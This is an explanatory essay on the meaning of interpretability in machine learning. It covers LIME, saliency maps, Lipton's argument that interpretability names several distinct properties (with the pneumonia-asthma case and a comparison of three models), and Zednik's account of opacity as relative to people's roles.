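# What "interpretable" means in machine learning: the case for several concepts

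## Opaque models and the question of what interpretability means

In machine learning, interpretability is roughly the degree to which people can understand a model or its behaviour. Engineers want it so that they can find a model's faults, and regulators want it so that they can check whether a model discriminates. People who were refused a loan by a model want to know why. The European Union's 2016 data protection regulation mentions a right to an explanation of algorithmic decisions. Writers agree on little beyond the rough definition. Many use "explainability" as a synonym, and *Philosophy of science at sea* (Beisbart and Räz, 2022), a review of the philosophical literature, discusses the two together because neither computer scientists nor philosophers agree on how to distinguish them.

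### How a model learns from examples

A traditional program follows rules that its programmers wrote. In machine learning, programmers specify only how the program should learn, and it derives its rules for making predictions from data. The most common form is supervised learning, which uses examples labelled with the right answers. Suppose a hospital wants a model that predicts whether a patient has flu. It gathers the records of past patients, each labelled "flu" or "not flu" by a doctor. The model is a formula $f_\theta(x)$ that turns a record $x$ into a prediction, where $\theta$ stands for the formula's adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, a computer searches for values of $\theta$ that make the predictions match the labels as closely as possible. The developers then fix the parameters and test the model on labelled records that they kept out of the training.

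Different kinds of models have different parameters. A linear model multiplies each input by a number, called its weight, and adds up the results. For example, it might add points for sneezing and for a headache, and subtract points for the absence of fatigue. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes such weights as strengths of association between each input and the label. A decision tree is a branching series of simple questions, such as whether the patient's diastolic blood pressure is over 150, and the last answer on a path leads to the prediction. Training a tree means choosing the questions and the cut-off values.

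A neural network consists of many small units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the outputs of units in the previous layer by weights, adds them up, applies a simple non-linear function (for instance, one that turns negative numbers into zero) and sends the result on. The first layer receives the input, such as the pixels of a photograph, and the last gives the prediction. The layers in between are called "hidden", and a network with many of them is called "deep". Training starts from arbitrary weights and repeatedly changes them slightly in whatever direction reduces the error. In slides for a talk called *Explaining Explanations*, the computer scientist Leilani Gilpin describes this as telling the hidden layers to do more of whatever they did when the answer was right and less of it when the answer was wrong. Nobody specifies beforehand what the layers should do. Training can use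 a lot of data. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013), for example, describes an image classifier trained on 1.2 million photographs with labels from 1,000 classes.

### Why reading the parameters is not enough

Anyone who has a network's file can look up every number in it. Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018) point out in their survey *Explaining Explanations* that, in that sense, a full account of a network is always available as a list of its parameters and mathematical operations. Their example is ResNet, a popular image classifier with about 50 million parameters, which performs about ten billion arithmetic operations to classify one picture. At one operation a second, day and night, a person would need more than 300 years to follow one classification.

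Even after those 300 years, the person would know that a certain unit in a certain layer had the value 0.7, but would probably have no idea what 0.7 meant. A linear model's weight for headaches applies to a feature people recognise, whereas a weight deep inside a network applies to the output of another unit, which depends on still others. Beisbart and Räz attribute the difficulty to these interactions, which are so complex that scientists cannot easily match the units' activity to features that people recognise in the data. Sometimes there may be no familiar feature to match. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reviews *mechanistic interpretability*, which is research that explains a network by finding the internal parts and steps that cause its behaviour, and says that networks may represent concepts for which people have no words.

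Writers call such models opaque, or "black boxes". The term "black box" covers two situations that call for different remedies. Following the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, Sokol and Flach (2021) note in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* that a model may be a black box because a company keeps it secret, though its makers may understand it well, or because it is too complicated for anyone to grasp. Models other than neural networks can also be too complicated to grasp. A drawing of a small decision tree explains a lot to someone who knows how to read one, but Sokol and Flach observe that such drawings stop explaining much as the tree grows, because many readers can no longer take them in. A linear model with thousands of inputs has the same problem.

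### Explaining one prediction and explaining a model

When a model is too large to read, researchers often study how its output depends on its input rather than examine its inner workings. They call the results post-hoc explanations because they come after training. Two of these methods come up repeatedly in the dispute over interpretability.

A saliency map marks the parts of an input that most influenced a prediction. Simonyan and colleagues start with a linear model, where the size of each pixel's weight would show how much that pixel mattered to the score for "dog". A deep network's score is far from linear over all possible images, but near a particular image a linear formula approximates it, much as a straight line approximates a short stretch of a curve. The weights in that formula are the derivatives of the score with respect to the pixels, which show how fast the score would change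 with a slight change to each pixel. One backward pass through the network computes all the derivatives. The map displays them as an image, with bright spots where they are large.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) does not need access to the network at all. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it as a way to explain any classifier by building a simple stand-in for it, a surrogate model, around one case. To explain the classification of an email, LIME makes many copies of the email with random words missing and runs the original model on each. It then fits a linear model to the answers, giving more weight to the copies that most resemble the original. Formally, it looks for the simple model $g$ that minimises

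$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

where $f$ is the original model, $\pi_x$ measures closeness to the case $x$, $\mathcal{L}$ is the surrogate's error in imitating $f$ near $x$, and $\Omega$ is a penalty for complexity. In practice Ribeiro and colleagues simply capped the number of words that the surrogate could use. The user sees a short list of words with weights. For a flu prediction the list might show sneezing and headache counting in favour and the lack of fatigue counting against.

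One of their examples shows why people want such lists. A classifier sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and got 94% of the test messages right. LIME's explanation of one of its predictions featured the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier had learned a pattern peculiar to the data set, and its test score didn't reveal the problem because the test messages had the same pattern.

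The method's inventors acknowledge two limits. A list of image patches cannot reveal that a model labels photographs "retro" because of their sepia tint, since the tint covers the whole image. And if a model's behaviour is highly non-linear even near the case being explained, there may be no faithful linear surrogate.

Both methods give *local* explanations, which cover a single prediction and its near neighbours. A *global* explanation covers the model's behaviour on every input. A small linear model's weights provide a global explanation because they apply to every case. A saliency map may not apply to other inputs, and Lipton warns that moving a single pixel may produce a very different map. The difference matters because a doctor with one patient has to decide whether to act on one prediction, whereas the hospital has to decide whether to install the model. Ribeiro and colleagues separate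 these as trusting a prediction and trusting a model, and they stress that an input that matters a great deal overall may not matter in a given case, or the reverse. For the hospital's decision, they propose explaining a varied set of cases, which gives the hospital a sample of the model's behaviour that may or may not be enough.

### Two definitions

So far, "understanding a model" has covered reading its weights, following its calculations, knowing what influenced one prediction and knowing how it behaves in general. A definition of interpretability should specify which of these count, but published definitions differ on this.

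Gilpin and colleagues say the goal of interpretability is to describe a system's internals in a way humans can understand. The description must be simple enough for a person to follow and use words that mean something to that person. They contrast this with completeness, which means describing accurately how the system operates, and they expect the two to conflict. For example, a full list of ResNet's parameters is as complete as an explanation can be, but it is hardly interpretable.

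In *Interpretable machine learning* (2019), Murdoch, Singh and colleagues define the term as the extraction of relevant knowledge from a model about relationships that the data contain or that the model has learned. Beisbart and Räz quote this definition from the published version. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues count knowledge as relevant if it gives a particular audience insight into a problem that audience cares about. They remark that a doctor diagnosing one patient will want different information from an engineer checking whether an image classifier discriminates by race.

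A model can be interpretable under one of these definitions but not another. Suppose biologists train a large network on genetic data and, by probing its predictions, find two genes that seem to act together. They have extracted relevant knowledge from a network whose internals nobody can describe. Or suppose a hospital has a tiny decision tree that predicts late payment from billing codes. Anyone can follow its internals from top to bottom, but a medical researcher would learn nothing about disease from doing so.

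The gap may be smaller than these cases suggest. Murdoch and colleagues count relationships "learned by the model", so an account of what a network has learned can qualify, and such an account partly describes the network. Gilpin and colleagues include LIME in their survey of ways to explain a network's processing, although LIME doesn't use the internals that their definition mentions. Beisbart and Räz seem about right to say only that the two requirements differ at least at first sight.

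Later work has not settled what interpretability means. Sokol and Flach list 17 terms, from "transparency" to "sensemaking", that authors often use interchangeably, and they found circular definitions in which a thing is explainable when we can interpret it. Two papers from 2026 still define interpretability differently. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) ties it to a model's inner workings, and mainly to the form of the model's formula rather than the particular values of its parameters. *GFGE* (2026), which proposes a way to unify explanation methods, defines it as the degree to which an observer can derive a meaningful understanding from something, which can be an event or a written account as well as a model.

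### Several meanings, several aspects, several means

The claim that interpretability is "many things" has at least three possible meanings, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

The claim that there are several concepts of interpretability can be a claim about the word "interpretable", that it has more than one sense. "Light" means both "not heavy" and "not dark", and two people who disagree over whether a suitcase is light may only be using different senses. If "interpretable" is like that, a researcher who calls a network interpretable and a colleague who denies it may not really disagree, and using separate words would clear up the confusion.

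It can also be a claim about the thing the word refers to. Physical fitness, for example, includes strength and stamina, which are aspects of fitness rather than senses of the word "fitness". A weightlifter may have more strength and a marathon runner more stamina. New vocabulary would not settle which of them is fitter, because we would still have to decide how much each aspect counts.

It can instead be a claim about methods. Several drugs bring down a fever, and doctors can use a thermometer to find out which works best. If interpretability methods are related in this way, they are alternative ways to do the same job, and researchers can rank them by results. Someone who accepts only this claim can keep a single definition of interpretability.

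Taken alone, saliency maps and LIME support only the claim about methods, since both are meant to show which parts of an input mattered. The definitions of Gilpin and colleagues and of Murdoch and colleagues seem to give two meanings of one word, but they could also describe two aspects of understanding a model, how it works and what one can learn from it. The definitions alone are not enough to tell which reading is right.

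### Four positions

One response is that the field needs only one good definition and has so far lacked it. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, argue that existing definitions give no way to test or design a model. They propose four formal conditions, the first of which is that a user can correctly predict the model's outputs. This single definition is relative to a user, so the same model can meet it for one person and fail it for another.

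A more radical response is to drop the term. Beisbart and Räz see the philosopher Maya Krishnan as going some way in this direction. Krishnan argued in 2020 that people should directly pursue the goals behind the demand for interpretability, such as justifying the use of a model or detecting discrimination, and that they can state these goals without mentioning interpretability.

Others hold that interpretability is in the eye of the beholder. Sokol and Flach come closest to saying this in their title. They define explainability as a process in which someone reasons about information from a model using what they already know, so a drawing of a decision tree may enlighten a statistician but mislead a layperson. Their version is moderate because they would test the person's understanding by asking questions. On a blunter version, an explanation is good if it satisfies its audience, and no further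 standard of correctness applies.

Pluralism is the view that interpretability is a family of properties or aspects, so calling a model interpretable is an incomplete claim until one says which of them is meant. In the best-known statement of this view, Lipton wrote in 2016 that interpretability is "not a monolithic concept". Beisbart and Räz add that people may weigh the aspects differently, but whether an explanation has dealt with a given aspect is still a matter of fact.

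## Lipton's argument of 2016 that interpretability names several properties

Lipton wrote his paper for a 2016 workshop on human interpretability in machine learning. In many papers of the time, researchers called a model interpretable without defining the word or arguing for the claim. Lipton reasoned that either researchers all agreed on a definition that nobody had written down, or the word had no settled meaning and the claims only looked scientific. His reading of the literature convinced him of the second explanation. Researchers wanted interpretability for different reasons, and they attributed it to different features of their models. Lipton was especially interested in the common claim that linear models are preferable to deep neural networks because people can interpret them.

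### What accuracy leaves out

The usual way to score a supervised model needs only its predictions on a test set and the right answers, so it works for any model, however opaque. Lipton infers that people who have this score and still ask for an interpretation must want something the score does not measure. He argues that the demand for interpretability arises when the formal goal of training differs from what matters once the model is in use. An employer that uses a model to choose whom to hire wants productive staff, but the choices must also be ethical and legal, and it is hard to write a formula for ethics that a computer could maximise. The data can also create a mismatch, because developers usually draw the test cases from the same source as the training cases, while the world in which the model operates may change, sometimes because of the model itself.

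This makes interpretation a substitute for a better score. Lipton accepts this in a 2018 revision, where he says that if people could write their real objectives as simple functions, they might just train models on them and consider the problem solved.

### The model that favoured asthma patients

Lipton's best example comes from a mid-1990s project that Caruana, Lou and colleagues described in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). The project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks did best. On one data set they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a linear model that outputs a probability. The AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived, so guessing scores 0.5.

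The researchers also trained a system that learned readable rules, and one of its rules was that asthma lowered a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. This pattern was in the data because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with a history of asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have withheld the care that kept asthma patients' death rate low. Test accuracy could not reveal the problem, because the asthma patients in the test set had received the same treatment.

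The team decided not to use the neural networks on patients. They inferred from the rule system, which had learned the asthma pattern, that the networks must have learned it too. Nobody had found the pattern by looking inside a network. The team knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining without the asthma feature, but they worried that they could not tell what else might need correcting. If pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, for example, a network might have learned that pregnancy was safe. They chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could correct it by changing the weight.

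Caruana and colleagues later built a more flexible readable model from the records of 14,199 of these patients, training it on 9,847 and testing it on the rest. The model adds up a separate curve for each feature, which a doctor can view as a graph, and a few terms for pairs of features. It reached an AUC of 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression on the same data. It showed the asthma pattern and also lower risks for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which the researchers suspected had a similar cause. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a talk for the AAAS, a scientific society, explains that nobody had noticed those patterns in the 1990s because the old rule system had learned no rules about chest pain or heart disease. The speaker believes that the networks had learned them, which would justify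 the team's fear of problems it could not see.

### Five aims

Lipton sorts the reasons for wanting interpretability into five groups: trust, causality, transferability, informativeness, and fair and ethical decisions.

Trust is the vaguest of these. If it only means confidence that a model predicts well, then a good test score is enough and interpretability adds nothing. It could also mean feeling at ease with a model, whether or not that serves any purpose. Or it could mean being willing to hand over control, and then it matters which cases the model gets wrong as well as how many. If a model errs only where people would err too, they lose nothing by leaving the decision to it. The pneumonia networks probably failed this test, since no doctor would consider asthma a reason to send a pneumonia patient home.

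Researchers interested in causality hope to learn something about the world from a model, as a simple regression might reveal a link between smoking and lung cancer. Training finds only associations, which some unobserved factor may explain, but an association that people can read may suggest a hypothesis to test. Being able to read a model does not make its patterns causal. Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing a feature and retraining their own model would change the curves for some of the other features.

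Transferability is a model's ability to work in conditions that differ from its training conditions. Lipton uses the pneumonia model as an example, because using it to assign treatment would change the treatment and so invalidate the predictions. Sometimes people change the conditions on purpose. The credit-scoring company FICO cited interpretability as a reason for using logistic regression, yet borrowers can improve their scores by asking for higher credit limits without changing their spending. A readable model can evidently be easy to game, so this aim may conflict with some of the others.

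A model is informative if it helps a person make a decision. Lipton gives the example of a doctoral student who asks her advisor where to submit a paper. An advisor who just names a conference may be right, but the student can't combine that answer with what she knows. A diagnostic model could help a doctor by pointing to similar past cases, even if the doctor learns nothing about how the model works.

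Finally, people want to know whether decisions are fair. Courts use models to predict whether a defendant will reoffend, and a high accuracy score is little assurance that the predictions do not discriminate by race. Lipton adds that people should be able to contest such decisions. To do so, they need an explanation whose claims could be shown to be false, and a way to get the decision changed if those claims are false. He found that little of the published work addressed this.

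A model can be suitable for one purpose but not another. In slides for a talk, Caruana (2022) calls the original pneumonia model correct for actuarial use. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die given the care hospitals actually provide, and the asthma pattern improves that forecast. But the model needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment.

### Three kinds of transparency

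Lipton divides the features that supposedly make models interpretable into transparency, which concerns how a model works, and post-hoc explanation, which concerns what else people can learn from the model. He distinguishes three kinds of transparency.

A model is *simulatable* if a person can take in the whole of it at once. In practice, this means someone with the input and the parameters could work through every step of a prediction in a reasonable time. Lipton notes that this could depend on the size of the model or on the number of steps in one prediction. In a decision tree, these can differ a lot because a prediction follows only one path.

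A model is *decomposable* if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. This rules out models that use anonymous or heavily processed features. Lipton warns against taking even readable weights at face value. In a model of flu risk, for example, the weight for vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

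*Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure. For linear models, mathematicians understand how the error varies with the parameters and can prove that training will reach a unique solution, even on unseen data. Lipton wrote that modern deep learning had no such guarantee.

Caruana and colleagues had also built a model with 4,456 terms to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, and called it surprisingly intelligible. By Lipton's definitions, the model is not simulatable, because nobody could hold 4,456 terms in mind. The intelligibility they described was mostly decomposability, since each term is a graph that a doctor can inspect, and usually fewer than 100 terms matter for a given patient.

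### Four kinds of post-hoc explanation

Text explanations put a decision into words. In one system that Lipton discusses, one model chooses actions and another describes the first model's strategy. The second model learned from human players' explanations, so it may produce what a person would say rather than the first model's actual reasons.

Visualisations are meant to show what a model has learned. For example, researchers altered a picture step by step to increase the activity of certain hidden units in an image classifier, and dog faces appeared all over it, probably because the training set contained so many animals.

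Lipton gives saliency maps and LIME as examples of local explanations. In 2018 he added the criticism that when LIME explains an image using patches of it, how informative the explanation is may depend strongly on how the user divides the image. Since LIME has no rigorously defined objective, nobody can say which settings are correct.

Explanation by example presents the training cases that the model treats as most similar to a new case. Software can find them by comparing the activity of the model's hidden units. A doctor might learn that a model classified a tumour as malignant because the tumour resembled certain others. Doctors similarly cite case studies to support a treatment.

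Lipton observes that humans have none of the three kinds of transparency, but they justify their decisions in words and by analogy with other cases. People who prefer human decision-makers because humans can explain themselves are relying on post-hoc interpretability, so they cannot consistently reject a model just because its workings are hidden.

Lipton does not find the comparison reassuring. University admissions officers have attributed their decisions to virtues such as leadership or originality, but several journalists and social scientists say these words often disguised racial or gender discrimination. Developers who design explanations to satisfy people may likewise produce plausible but misleading ones, even unintentionally. Suppose a hospital had trained a text generator on doctors' notes and attached it to the pneumonia network. The generator might have explained an asthma patient's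 low risk by mentioning a steady pulse and a normal temperature, and doctors would probably have preferred that explanation to the true one. In the 2018 version, Lipton complains that the literature has dodged the question of whether explanations are correct, sometimes by asking people which ones they prefer.

### Three models compared

A constructed example shows how the kinds of transparency come apart. Suppose a hospital has three models for predicting death from pneumonia.

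The linear model uses 1,000 features that engineers computed from patients' records, such as the logarithm of one blood value multiplied by another. It has 1,000 weights and a constant, and its training includes a penalty on the squares of the weights (this is called regularisation). The decision tree has a depth of five, so it contains at most $1+2+4+8+16=31$ tests, all of them in plain terms such as "is the patient over 70?" The neural network has two inputs, age and temperature, and three hidden units:

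$$f(x) = b + \sum_{j=1}^{3} v_j \max(0,\; w_{j1}x_1 + w_{j2}x_2 + c_j)$$

That makes six weights $w$, three constants $c$, three output weights $v$ and one constant $b$, or 13 parameters.

| Kind of transparency | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulatability, by steps per prediction | Tree (5 tests) | Network (21 operations) | Linear model (2,000 operations) |
| Simulatability, by size | Network (13 numbers) | Tree (up to 31 tests) | Linear model (1,001 numbers) |
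| Decomposability | Tree | Network (arguably) | Linear model |
| Algorithmic transparency | Linear model | Tree | Network |

The network's 21 operations are nine multiplications, nine additions and three comparisons with zero. The linear model needs 1,000 multiplications and 1,000 additions, which would take a person over half an hour at one operation per second.

The tree is clearly the most decomposable of the three, since every part of it is a question that a nurse could answer. The order of the other two is debatable. The linear model's weights have a simple role, but they apply to features that mean nothing to a doctor. The network's inputs are familiar, but a hidden unit that mixes age and temperature has no everyday name. With only two inputs, however, one can draw each unit as a line on a chart of age against temperature, which seems enough to make the network more decomposable than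 the linear model.

Judged by how it is trained, the linear model is the most interpretable of the three. With the usual measures of error, the penalty ensures that there is exactly one best set of weights, and training will find it. The usual way to build a tree is to pick the best available test at each step. Each choice is easy to follow, but the finished tree may not be the best one possible, and slightly different data may lead to a different first test and so a different tree. The network has no unique best solution, because swapping its hidden units changes the parameters without changing any prediction. Training from different starting weights may also produce networks that make different predictions.

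The linear model ranks last in the first three comparisons and first in the fourth, so which of the three models is most interpretable depends on the kind of interpretability meant.

Some experimental evidence supports counting operations. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) asked 1,000 people to work out the predictions of small trees, logistic regressions and neural networks by hand, and to say how a small change in the input would affect those predictions. People became slower and less accurate as the number of operations grew. They did better with trees and logistic regressions than with networks. However, none of the models had more than five inputs, so this result does not conflict with ranking a 1,000-feature linear model last.

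### Are linear models more interpretable than deep ones?

Lipton answers that linear models are not more interpretable in every respect. He grants that they have more algorithmic transparency, but they stop being simulatable with enough features and stop being decomposable with heavily processed features.

The constructed example does not fully prove this, since a network with one hidden layer is not deep. A deep network with 50 million parameters would be much harder to simulate than the linear model with 1,000 features. Lipton has two better reasons. First, a fair comparison should involve models of similar accuracy. Linear models often need elaborate engineered features to match deep networks, which can work on nearly raw data, and he cites his own work in which linear models approached the accuracy of recurrent networks (networks for sequences) only by giving up decomposability. This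 reason is only half convincing, because his definition of decomposability also requires the calculations to make sense, and a deep network's calculations do not. Second, deep networks learn rich internal representations that people can visualise, put into words or use to find similar cases, which gives these networks an advantage for some kinds of post-hoc explanation. This refutes the claim that linear models are "strictly more interpretable", but a linear model is still the more interpretable choice in many situations.

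Someone could object that Lipton relies on linear models of an awkward size, whereas the popular claim is about linear models in general. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, gave that claim a precise form. They count one class of models as more interpretable than another, with respect to a given question, if the question belongs to a fundamentally easier class of computing problems for those models. They considered models with yes-or-no inputs and asked three questions:

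- What is the smallest change to the input that would reverse the decision?
- What is the smallest set of facts about the input that guarantees the decision, whatever the other facts are?
- If some of the inputs are unknown, how many ways of filling them in lead to a "yes"?

Given standard assumptions such as P ≠ NP, the first two questions are easier for a computer to answer about linear models than about neural networks, while the third is equally hard for both. All three are easier to answer about a slightly generalised kind of decision tree than about networks. These results support the popular view better than Lipton's remarks would suggest. However, they concern how a computer's work grows as models get larger, and Barceló and colleagues do not claim that theirs is the right notion of interpretability.

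Their comparison of trees with linear models, however, supports Lipton's argument. Finding the smallest set of facts that guarantees a decision is easy for a linear model, because one can take the facts with the largest weights in favour of the decision until the rest could not overturn it. For trees, the problem is NP-complete, so no fast general method exists if P ≠ NP. Counting the inputs that get a "yes" is easy for a tree, because one can add up the inputs that reach each "yes" leaf, but it is very hard for a linear model. So even with a single formal notion of interpretability, the ranking depends on the question. It can also depend on whether the question is about one prediction or the whole model. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024), which extends this approach, proves that finding a sufficient set of facts is harder for linear models when the set has to work for every input.

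### Does this prove that there are several concepts?

Lipton concludes that interpretability is several distinct ideas. The variety of methods does not establish this, because different methods may do the same job. The variety of aims does not establish it either. Tailors and astronomers measure distance for different purposes, but distance is still one property. Interpretability could likewise be one property that is useful for trust, science and fairness.

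The conflicting rankings are better evidence. Two conflicting rankings of the same property cannot both be correct. Both rankings in the table above are correct, because the network has fewer parts than the tree and the tree needs fewer steps to make a prediction. They must therefore be rankings of different properties.

A defender of a single concept could object, with what seems like good reason, that algorithmic transparency is irrelevant because it describes how people obtained a model rather than the model itself. Excluding algorithmic transparency would only remove the linear model from first place. The order of the tree and the network would still depend on whether one counts parts or steps.

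A better reply is that different properties need not mean different concepts. Simulatability and decomposability could be aspects of interpretability, as strength and stamina are aspects of fitness. Or "interpretable" could work like "affordable", which has one meaning even though a house may be affordable to one buyer and not to another. On that view, the definition leaves the person and the purpose to be specified, and Carlos Zednik's 2019 argument that people in different roles need different questions answered would be about how to specify them. The rankings rule out a single scale on which every model has a place, but they are consistent with several senses of the word, several aspects of one thing, or one sense that is relative to a person and a purpose.

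### Two rules and how well researchers follow them

Lipton's practical advice holds whichever of these views is right. Before calling a model interpretable, researchers should choose a specific definition. If they mean a form of transparency, they can show directly that the model has it. If they offer a post-hoc explanation, they should state a clear objective and give evidence that the explanation achieves it.

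Papers from 2025 and 2026 follow this advice only in part. Some define the term before using it. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025), for instance, counts a model as interpretable if its user, reasoning from the same inputs, reaches the same results. But a paper's later claims do not always fit its definition. In *Transparent AI*, Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues (2025) define interpretability as how easily a person can understand a model's logic, and then call decision trees and linear regression inherently transparent. By their definition, transparency should depend on the size of the tree and the nature of the features, as Lipton pointed out in 2016.

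Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the best figures on how common definitions and tests are. They had a language model answer fixed yes-or-no questions about what interpretability papers claim to do. These are the results for three 2025 conferences: ICLR (machine learning), CVPR (computer vision) and ACL (language processing).

| Share of papers that claim to | ICLR | CVPR | ACL |
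|---|---|---|---|
| Give a formal mathematical definition | 11% | 0% | 4% |
| Test whether explanations are faithful to the model | 61% | 62% | 55% |
| Show a concrete practical effect by experiment | 78% | 85% | 86% |
| Run a user study | 11% | 19% | 20% |

The figures are rough. The researchers checked 25 of the language model's answers from their main survey and agreed with 88%. The first row also sets a stricter standard than Lipton did, since he would presumably accept a clear definition in words. More papers must follow his first rule than the row suggests, though it is hard to say how many. Researchers and practitioners still do not agree on terms. In interviews reported in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), 10 of 15 practitioners took interpretability to mean understanding the model itself, including its inner workings. In October 2026, *GFGE* still described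 the varying use of key terms as an obstacle to comparing methods.

Papers do better on the second rule, but a test counts only if it fits the objective. A faithfulness test is good evidence for an explanation that is supposed to describe the model. If the explanation is supposed to help doctors, somebody has to test whether it does, and few papers do so. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched the literature of the previous decade and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI, but could confirm a human evaluation in only 128, or 0.7%. This share is probably too low, because they looked only at papers whose titles or abstracts contained phrases such as "user evaluation", but they point out that even a tenfold undercount would raise it only to 7%. Some of the studies they found merely asked participants whether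 they thought something was explainable, which is the kind of evidence Lipton had warned about.

People who use these methods have similar trouble. Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, and 44% said they had not known how to check the quality of an explanation. Nearly a quarter had not checked whether their explanations were correct, and most of those had assumed the explanations were correct because they matched their expectations.

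Several 2026 papers have renewed Lipton's demand. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, want interpretability methods to produce claims that are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) applies the reproducibility requirement to circuits, which are parts of a network that supposedly explain one of its behaviours. It considers an audit that European law might require, in which two auditors should reach the same conclusion. The circuits did not meet this standard, because analysts who made different but defensible choices got different explanations, even when the size of the circuit was held fixed.

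## Zednik's argument of 2019 that different people need different questions answered

Lipton told researchers to say which kind of interpretability they mean, but he did not say which kind a bank clerk, a regulator or a refused customer should want. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, tries to work this out from people's jobs. He argues that people who deal with the same model lack different pieces of knowledge, so there are many black box problems. A technique for explaining models therefore has to be judged by whether it answers the question of the person asking.

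### Opacity as a particular person's ignorance

The argument starts from a definition that the philosopher Paul Humphreys gave in 2009, when he was writing about computer simulations in fields such as high-energy physics. A system is opaque to a person X at a time t if, at t, X does not know all of the system's "epistemically relevant elements". An element can be a step in the calculation or a passing state of the machine. On Zednik's gloss, it is relevant if X can cite it to explain another element or the final output. (He writes as if X must already know the element, but then nobody could ever be ignorant of one. He presumably means that X could cite it after learning it.)

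It follows that a system is opaque only in relation to a particular person. A program can stop being opaque to a trainee within a week and remain opaque to a customer. More than one kind of fact can remove opacity. One can explain a computer's state by the magnetisation of its memory, by the string of ones and zeros stored there, or by the goal that the string represents, much as one can explain what a person does by her neurons or by her beliefs and desires. Zednik considers all of these explanations legitimate, but they are not equally useful to everyone. Developers can look up every weight in a network, yet they are often the first to ask for an explanation of it, so they must need something other than the weights.

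Taken literally, Humphreys' definition would make most machines opaque to most people, because a system is still opaque to somebody who knows all but one of the relevant facts. The definition is useful only if something limits which facts are relevant to a given person, and for Zednik that limit is the person's role. Opacity then varies with the role but is still a matter of fact, since a clerk either knows what to type into a system or doesn't. Beisbart and Räz argued something similar about explanations in 2022.

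### Six roles around one loan system

Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, sorted the people around a machine learning system into six roles. Zednik adopts these roles and one of the paper's examples, a system that helps a bank assess loan applications. The bank has trained a model on past applicants' income, age and address and on whether they repaid on time. For a new applicant, the model produces a number called RISK, in this example 0.794.

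| Role | In the bank | What this person needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The teller who enters the data and receives the output | The format of each entry, and that RISK is the number to pass on |
| Executor | The back-office employee who decides on the loan | That 0.794 means a fairly high risk |
| Decision-subject | The applicant | Which factors contributed to the decision |
| Data-subject | Past applicants whose records trained the model | Which of their personal data the bank has kept for training |
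| Creator | The engineers | Which internal variables lead from input to output, so that they can change the result |
| Examiner | A regulator or lawyer | Whether the model associates a foreign birthplace with high risk |

Suppose the applicant was born on 7 March 1985, and the system expects the date as 19850307. If the teller types 07031985 instead, the 0.794 may be unrelated to her chance of repaying. A teller could make this mistake even with knowledge of every weight in the model.

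Some philosophers had argued that opacity stops no one except a model's creators from doing their job. Zednik replies that they overlook how varied the jobs are. The teller and the back-office employee are somewhat weak examples for this reply. Their problems are real, but a page of instructions would solve them, and they could arise with any badly labelled machine. The applicant, the regulator and the engineers have a problem peculiar to machine learning, because nobody wrote down what they need to know.

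One person can have several roles. Tomsett and colleagues point out that someone who plans a drive with a phone app is the operator, executor and decision-subject at once. They also disagreed among themselves about who the executor is when a system advises doctors. It could be the doctor, who is responsible for the treatment, or the patient, who ultimately decides on it.

### Marr's three levels and four questions

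The needs in the table are fairly obvious, but they might not be for a more complicated system. To find a general rule, Zednik borrows a scheme from the vision scientist David Marr, who in 1982 distinguished three levels at which one can explain anything that processes information. One of Marr's examples was a supermarket cash register.

The *computational* level concerns what the machine computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The register adds up prices, which suits a shop because shoppers expect that buying nothing costs nothing and that the total doesn't depend on the order of the goods or on whether they pay for them together or in two batches. The *algorithmic* level concerns how the machine adds, for example by working in decimal digits and carrying from one column to the next. The *implementational* level concerns where this happens, in which gears or transistors. An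 answer at one level does not settle the others, since two registers can both add but use different methods, and either method could run on gears or on chips.

Zednik turns this into four questions about the loan system. Let $f$ be the function that takes the system from its input state to its output state. To say *what* the system does is to describe $f$: for this combination of income, date of birth and address, the value of RISK is 0.794. To say *why*, one has to go outside the system. Let $f'$ be the pattern in the world that connects applicants' real incomes, ages and addresses with how often they fail to repay. The why-question has an answer if $f$ tracks $f'$. *How*-questions are about the intermediate states through which the system carries out $f$,

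$$s_{in} \rightarrow s_1 \rightarrow s_2 \rightarrow \dots \rightarrow s_n \rightarrow s_{out}$$

and *where*-questions are about the physical parts in which those states occur.

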